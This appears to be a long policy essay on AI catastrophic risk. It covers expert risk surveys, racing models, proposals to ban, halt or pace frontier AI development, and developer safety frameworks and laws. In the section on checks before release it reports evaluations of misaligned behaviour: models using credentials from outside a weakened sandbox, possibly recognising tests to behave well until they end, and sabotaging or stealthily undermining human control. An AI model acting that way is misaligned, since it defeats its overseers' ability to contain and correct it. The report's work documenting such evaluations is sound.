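A 2021 survey comes closest to measuring how experts divide the risk among different routes. It asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Of these, 75 answered. The medians for the five scenarios were nearly equal, between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other". Individual respondents divided the probability much less evenly. Every scenario was given 70% or more by at least one respondent, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

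Powerful misaligned systems take control in three of the five scenarios. The median respondent gave those three a combined 50%, making misalignment the leading kind of route but only about half of the total. However, the survey defined catastrophe very broadly, including a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

Newer surveys mostly ask for the overall probability of a catastrophe rather than the probability of each route to one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel surveyed in May and June 2026 and defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI would cause one.

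| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert attributes about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Both figures include wars and attacks in which AI does what people want, so neither is the share due to misalignment. The figures also depend on what is attributed to AI and what counts as a catastrophe. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming part of every path to disaster, so a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. A definition based on deaths leaves out outcomes in which humanity survives but loses its power.

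The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, said 70%, and the public said 35%. Forecasters most often expected such events to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The experts also saw a roughly 25% chance that two more of the largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly.

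MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives a gloomier picture of the near future. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, the 272 participants judged 24 risks. They thought 18 each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations took no further precautions. With practical, affordable precautions, they still put five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

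The Delphi study's threshold for "catastrophic" was much lower. A million deaths or $100 billion of damage would qualify, and so would the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with the forecasting panel's medians, which imply only about a 15% chance that any AI-driven event would kill 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2031. Part of the gap must come from the Delphi study's inclusion of slow and intangible harms. The rest may reflect who took part, or how differently people answer when they consider 24 dangers one at a time.

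The MIT study ranked competitive dynamics second in expected severity, behind dangerous capabilities. That supports Critch and Krueger's concern with many actors, but the ranking doesn't show how much of the total risk comes from competition, because a race between companies also makes several of the other risks worse.

### What researchers worry about

AI researchers in general seem less worried about extinction than safety specialists are. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Of the 3,718 who wrote down what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Larger shares named malicious use (10.6%), misinformation (8.8%), the effect on jobs (7.1%), alignment and control (4.0%) and the concentration of power (3.9%).

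O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. They may be right, but the question measures what comes to mind first. A researcher who thought there was a 5% chance of human extinction could still be more troubled by fake videos she saw every day. The response rate was 7.6%, and the respondents answered two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

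In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The experts' opinions formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that its owners can always turn off. The other sees it as an agent that may come to protect itself and resist control.

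The least worried respondents tended to know the least about the arguments. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although it is central to the argument that misaligned systems would seek power. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. But the correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment. The survey had a 10% response rate, and fewer than one in ten respondents were safety researchers.

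### From shares to priorities

A route's share of the risk is a poor guide to where to spend the next dollar. Suppose misalignment has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, all other routes together have a 5% chance, and only one of the two can happen. The other routes then make up a third of the total risk. If researchers halve the risk from misalignment, the other routes make up half of the total, even though they are no more dangerous than before.

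Priorities depend on what additional effort would achieve. Suppose another $100 million would cut the risk from misalignment from 10% to 9.8%, because large teams already work on it, but would cut the risk from the neglected routes from 5% to 4.5%. Spending the money on the neglected routes would reduce risk by two and a half times as much, even though they pose the smaller risk.

In February 2026, a survey polled 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause, was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. They also rated whether people working on existential risk should put less or more effort into each problem, on a scale from −2 to +2. Takeovers by people using AI scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on them. Takeovers by misaligned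 AI scored −0.14.

The negative score came almost entirely from leaders who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work on misalignment. The score doesn't mean that these leaders thought misaligned AI was a minor danger, because someone could believe that misalignment was the largest single risk and still think it already received enough of the field's attention.

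Critics questioned how well the group represented the field. One wrote that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing a set of views, given them essays promoting work on human takeovers, and then polled them. He estimated that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that the attendees' own votes soon decided which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them. Another critic suggested judging the guest list by whether it included the sharpest dissenters from each school of thought, such as the campaign for a pause in AI development. He didn't know exactly who had been invited, but expected the meeting to get a middling score.

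The wording was also ambiguous. Some respondents may have voted for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one problem meant less for another. The −0.14 is small enough that a different mix of the two groups could have made it positive.

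## Preventing dangerous systems from being built

A takeover by misaligned AI, a takeover by people using AI, and a gradual loss of human influence all require somebody to build very capable systems. If governments could prevent anyone from building them, they would reduce all three risks without needing to know which was the largest. But they would have to stop nearly every developer, because those they missed could still build such systems.

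### Why one careful developer is not enough

Suppose each of n developers has a probability p of building a catastrophic system, and their failures are independent. The chance that all avoid catastrophe is (1−p)^n, so the chance that at least one fails is 1−(1−p)^n. If p is 5%, this chance is about 23% for five developers and 40% for ten. Making one of the five perfectly safe would reduce the 23% only to about 19%.

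The assumption that developers fail independently is doubtful, because they use similar methods and hire one another's staff, so they may all make the same mistake. If they always succeeded or failed together, the risk would be 5% however many there were. The actual risk is probably between 5% and the formula's result. The formula also treats p as fixed, although competition can raise it.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how this might happen. Several teams with different levels of skill race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The model also includes enmity, which is how much each team minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe, from 0 (not at all) to 1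 (as much as a disaster).

If the teams know one another's skill, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, that level is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader were more careful, the second team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions, and would have nothing to lose by trying. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

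More teams and more hostility between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, more information can also increase it, because a team that knows how far it trails also knows how many precautions it must drop to catch up. The model is very simple. It has a single winner, the teams can't make binding agreements, and they don't answer to a government.

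In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, which the blogger thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, though they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

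### Turning a danger into a rule

To ban dangerous systems, lawmakers have to define them, find a measurable sign of danger, detect violations, and make violators stop. Definitions usually concern capabilities, but nobody can test a system before it exists, and testing it once it is built may be too late. Developers know roughly how many arithmetic operations a training run will use, and models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. Lawmakers therefore use this number, called training compute, as a rough sign of danger.

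Proposals set different thresholds for training compute. US Senate bill S. 2938 defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial website that summarises legislation. The bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, subject to Congress's approval. MIRI's proposed treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the bill's threshold. Several existing models exceed the treaty's limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24.

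Any fixed limit also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^26 operations would fall below a limit of 10^25 in just over two years, and would take about 1.2×10^24 after four. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of average progress.

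A regulator could lower the limit every year to keep up, but each reduction would bring smaller groups of chips under supervision, and eventually people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Training compute also doesn't reflect improvements made after training, such as giving a model more time to reason about each problem.

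### What inspectors can count

Training compute is still easier to check than most alternatives, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies make them. Scher and colleagues would track new chips from the factory and find existing ones through a combination of sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections. They insist on finding existing chips, even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of chips that escape monitoring, not their share of the total. They don't think voluntary registration would be enough, since the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

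Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5×10^14 useful operations a second, secretly training a model with 10^24 operations on them would take about four years. But if training efficiency kept tripling every year, then four years from now the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 18 days.

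That is why the MIRI proposal also restricts research into better algorithms. Research is much harder to track than chips, but Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Inspectors could interview these people and protect whistleblowers. They could also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest forbidden research. This part of the plan looks the most fragile because AI systems are doing a growing share of the research, and interviewing every expert would not reveal what unmonitored AI agents had discovered.

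Inspectors would also have to tell whether a chip was training a new model or only running an existing one. Scher and colleagues expect this to require physical access at first. They hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of this checking and allow more uses with fewer inspections. Even with remote checks, inspectors would need to know where the chips were, because an owner could decline to install the necessary update.

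Some projects might escape these measures. A government could build a secret data centre, though Scher and colleagues doubt that large ones exist yet. Someone might also find a way to build powerful AI with far less computing power than today's methods require.

### Three designs

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ban in American law, MIRI wants an international halt, and Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it.

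| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | MIRI's halt | Amodei's pacing plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Superintelligence, systems with certain warning signs and, for a time, all advanced AI development | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Using new frontier models to improve later ones, and models that pose an unacceptable risk |
| Measurable trigger | 10^25 operations for the temporary pause | 10^24 operations, with monitoring from 10^22 | A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each significantly more capable model |
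| Detection | A new federal department | Chip tracking, inspections and intelligence | Audits and evaluators inside companies |
| Enforcement | Prison and forced closure of companies | Sanctions, then measures to disrupt a project | Government power to block training and release |
| Who must comply | Anyone under US law | Ideally every country, led by the US and China | US frontier developers, with wider coordination later |
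| When it ends | The pause ends once safety rules exist, but the ban is permanent | When alignment methods have worked reliably for years | No fixed end |

### A ban in American law

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and changed its definition of superintelligence before introducing it on September 23. Their original summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. Their later press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. This is still broad, since a system only slightly better than people would qualify. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

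Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so the bill also bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

A separate pause would cover advanced systems, which the bill defines as systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing such a system and get approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call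 the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

The main objection to the wording is that it may ban systems people already use. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen points out that one of the six characteristics is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with that capacity, even inside a company. But its sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, and hacking is another of the six characteristics. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

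The sponsors may not mind if the ban covers some current frontier models. Casar said it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI that replaces humans in developing new AI, though he also told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems. But the objection is serious for a law with 20-year sentences. Almost any chatbot can deceive somebody, and a ban on possession could apply to someone who had only downloaded an open-weight model. Congress could fix this by specifying how well a system must perform on a particular test before the ban applies, which would answer Schlangen's complaint about vagueness.

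Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

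The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress that received it. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, but unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to start again. President Trump could also veto a new bill. Casar now wants to start with a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain's Parliament also has a bill to ban superintelligence.

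### A halt that countries can check

MIRI's proposal is stricter and would apply far more widely. The United States and China would lead its implementation through an executive council, which could later admit other countries. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither.

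Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before anyone builds a dangerous system. Until then, inspectors only have to control training, which takes thousands of chips. Once a dangerous model exists, they would also have to control who runs it, which would be more invasive. If that model could do AI research, it might find more efficient algorithms and make the limits on hardware less effective.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but because they don't know how hard alignment is, they want an agreement that could last as long as necessary. Governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also require progress on misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.

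Chip tracking could reveal a secret project, but it could not stop a government that openly left the agreement. The other members would cut off its supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, then impose sanctions, then use "other means at their disposal". Scher and colleagues don't list these, but they mention past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. The other members would need to act quickly, because a country that kept its data centres could start training almost at once. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and rely on monitoring and political will to prevent a sudden breakout.

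They think the plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when they wrote it, but say it doesn't have political support yet. They therefore suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information, as countries have often done before arms-control treaties. The longer governments wait, the more chips they will have to find and the better the algorithms they will have to contain.

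### Slowing without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects both a ban and a halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this.

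Amodei's view of slowing down has changed, however. In his first essay, he wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have learned too little from the weak models of the time. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so there is much more to study. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

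The second essay proposes a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and controlling the pace of frontier AI development more generally. The law would let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

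The speed limit is the most novel part. Like Narayanan, Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk that people lose control. No company has reached that point, but AI already seems to be speeding up research. Reason reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI helped with research.

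Under Amodei's proposal, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He doesn't want to ban all use of AI in developing AI, since companies have used it for years to write routine code and make chips run more efficiently.

Making researchers wait before they use a new model to build the next one slows fast progress much more than slow progress. Suppose building the next model would take 120 days with the old model's help, and the new model doubles the speed of research. Without a waiting period, the work takes 60 days. With a 60-day wait, it takes 90, because researchers do half the work with the old model and the rest in 30 days with the new one. If the new model made research ten times faster, the wait would stretch the work from 12 days to 66. However quickly AI could do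 the research, a new generation would take about two months or longer. But a company could weaken the rule by making many small improvements and claiming that none was significant.

Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in an industry where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Meanwhile, Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

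*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continued during those six weeks. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it while AI progress accelerated, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

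If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, however small, a 60- to 90-day wait would make those delays about two months and three and a half to five months. All these figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a delay can be expensive for a company without postponing the danger much.

Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it longer. He also prefers to limit the computing power companies use for AI research, whereas Amodei would block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei's approach is better targeted if regulators can tell whether safety has kept up. But the science of risk assessment is so immature that people would dispute that judgement, so a limit on computing power, which regulators can measure, would be easier to enforce.

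### If a rival goes ahead

Critics of all three plans worry that another country would continue development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Amodei estimates that the American lead is usually 6 to 12 months.

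Even so, developers could reduce the risk by pausing when others do not. In the earlier example, if four of the five developers stopped, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 23% to 5%. This assumes that nobody replaced them and that the fifth was no more reckless than the others. The second assumption may be too hopeful if the careful developers were the first to stop. Still, the fact that someone else will build a dangerous system is not by itself a reason for everyone to build one.

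Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and would therefore probably need an international agreement.

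Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but he would deny it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment so that it couldn't overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, which would leave more room to slow down first and negotiate later.

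Neither government has shown much interest in a slowdown. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Roll Call reports that he also opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". He may have meant AI in general, because he had just proposed "superintelligence" as a new name for it.

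His administration has supported some precautions. Amodei notes that a White House accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline might help build the trust needed for a larger agreement, but it wouldn't limit which AI systems anyone can build.

The evidence on China's position is thinner. The commentator Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". He also quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's plan would restrict China's access to chips, so these reactions reveal little about how China would respond to a treaty that bound both countries equally, and they give no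 reason to think it would sign one.

### What a delay would cost

Slowing AI would also postpone its benefits. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, says that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Under MIRI's proposed halt, people would keep today's systems and could develop specialised ones for medicine. They would lose only the benefits that depended on more capable general systems, though those could be very large.

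A rough calculation can show when a halt to AI development would save more lives than it lost. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a halt that delayed it by ten years would lead to 60 million more deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, so the halt would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk by more than 0.75 points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the halt would have to cut the risk by more than 3.75 points.

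At Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5%, a halt that halved the risk would pass the easier of these tests but fail the harder one. Including future generations would greatly strengthen the case for waiting, but not for a halt that only let a more reckless developer take the lead. People who agree that the risk is serious can therefore disagree about a halt, because they expect different things from AI or because some doubt that a halt would work.

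### Who should set the pace

Amodei runs one of the companies his proposed rules would cover. Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Amodei's proposals would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already follows. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators can stay independent unless a government can punish the companies they examine. Scientific American reported a similar suspicion in June 2026, when Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause within days of confidentially filing to go public.

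Others worry more about the government. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects that rules only large companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from competition. Giving anyone so much control is dangerous, whether it is a regulator or a company that sets its own rules.

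Karpf's criticism was stronger against the first essay, which relied partly on companies setting standards together while legislators caught up. The second calls for binding laws and says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Anthropic's conduct illustrates why. It waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, while its chief executive recommends that the law require at least 60 days.

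## Checks on developers before training and release

No government has halted frontier AI development, so companies still make most decisions about which models to train and release. A careful developer works out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe, tests whether it could, and compares the results with a threshold. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and argues in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone then decides whether to proceed, and outsiders may check the reasoning. These steps began as voluntary promises, but European and Californian laws now require some of them. The US government has also shown that it can force a model off the market without a law written for that purpose.

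### From threat model to decision

Developers describe these steps in safety frameworks, written policies that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets thresholds for four threats. People with basic technical training might use a model to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A well-funded team might use one in place of the few experts who could design a new weapon. A misaligned system might sabotage work people trust it to do, most likely inside an AI company, where it could influence how its successors are trained. Finally, AI might automate research so fast that the other dangers arrive sooner. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although that threat alarmed the US government in June.

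Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, after evaluating it for dangerous capabilities related to each threat. In one exercise, specialists used the model on hard biology and chemistry problems. Most said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it.

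Developers test for misalignment by giving a model an opportunity to misbehave and observing what it does. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which it could solve only by escaping. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

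Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more exact. The company would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it saw, or expected to see, AI double the pace of progress. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain.

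Anthropic gave two answers on this threshold within two days. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, the technical report that accompanies a release, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a securities filing the next day, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold as a company, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both answers can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's direction. But thezvi disputes the first answer, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. That estimate concerns a somewhat different model, and faster research doesn't guarantee equally fast progress. Still, the estimate is so close to the threshold that it gives little reason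 to be confident either way.

Safeguards against misuse differ sharply from safeguards against misalignment. Anthropic promises to keep its filters, access controls and security against people seeking weapons at least as strong as they are now. For a misaligned system, it promises mainly to report on the system's abilities and tendencies, how it monitors the system, and how much risk remains. Its plans for automated research include more demanding measures, such as logging all critical AI development and searching the logs for trouble. The difference partly reflects what developers know how to do. A company can pay people to attack its filters and then fix the gaps they find, but a misaligned model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

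A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that known misalignment should cause little harm. The most important claim may be that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and the company's own alignment tests. Anthropic rates each as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion depends on combining them, so the shared blind spots that Bowkis and colleagues warn about would weaken it. Anthropic itself lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

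At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. Both bodies must approve the Risk Report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its rivals make the risk unavoidable. Risk Reports appear every three to six months, not with each model, so they work more like a regular audit than a check that every release must pass.

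METR, Frontier Design and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. A full outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The two November answers therefore matter in practice, because the company can meet the threshold overall without triggering the review if no single model has crossed it. The Trust can still ask for a review in that case.

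Other companies divide the threats differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It has none for misalignment, but it requires safeguards against a misaligned model once a model is capable enough in one of those areas. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind tries to measure the danger of misalignment more directly, by testing whether a model can reason well enough about its situation, and act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. DeepMind called this approach exploratory.

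### Who can enforce what

Much of this remains voluntary. The table covers the main rules and agreements that apply to frontier developers.

| Rule | Who it covers | Trigger | Main duties | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that offer models in the EU | Strictest duties normally start at 10^25 training operations | Test models, reduce severe risks, secure models, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
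| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Companies that sign | As above | Adopt a safety framework and report on each model | None of its own | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million, with lighter duties for smaller ones | 10^26 operations | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
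| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 10^26 operations | Publish a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Developers that choose to take part | Classified measure of cyber capability | None; may give the government early access | None | Framework finished in August but unpublished |
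| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Training or releasing frontier models | Internal controls, internal and external checks, board oversight | None | Signed on September 29 |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | No common threshold | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | None | Signed on November 9 |

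The EU's rules are the strongest. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The code of practice requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control as well as the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so misalignment gets the same formal treatment as misuse. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The investigations would be the first real test of whether the Commission will use its powers against frontier developers.

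California's law mostly holds companies to their own promises. A developer can write a weak framework and comply with it, but can be fined for breaking it. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. The smaller fine could still matter if a violation became public and embarrassed the company. Neither state's law gives officials the power to block a release.

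Federal action could weaken both state laws. President Trump's December 2025 executive order tries to discourage state AI rules that conflict with his policy and directs his advisers to seek a national law that would override them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The order can't repeal state laws, but Congress could override them. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked this autumn would have overridden much state law in exchange for federal rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi considers the bill not clearly better than no bill at all.

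Under the White House Accord, each company promises to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check this monitoring, bring in an independent evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage that also commits the companies to ensuring that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". But there is no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard notes, so each company can choose its evaluator and decide what the evaluator examines.

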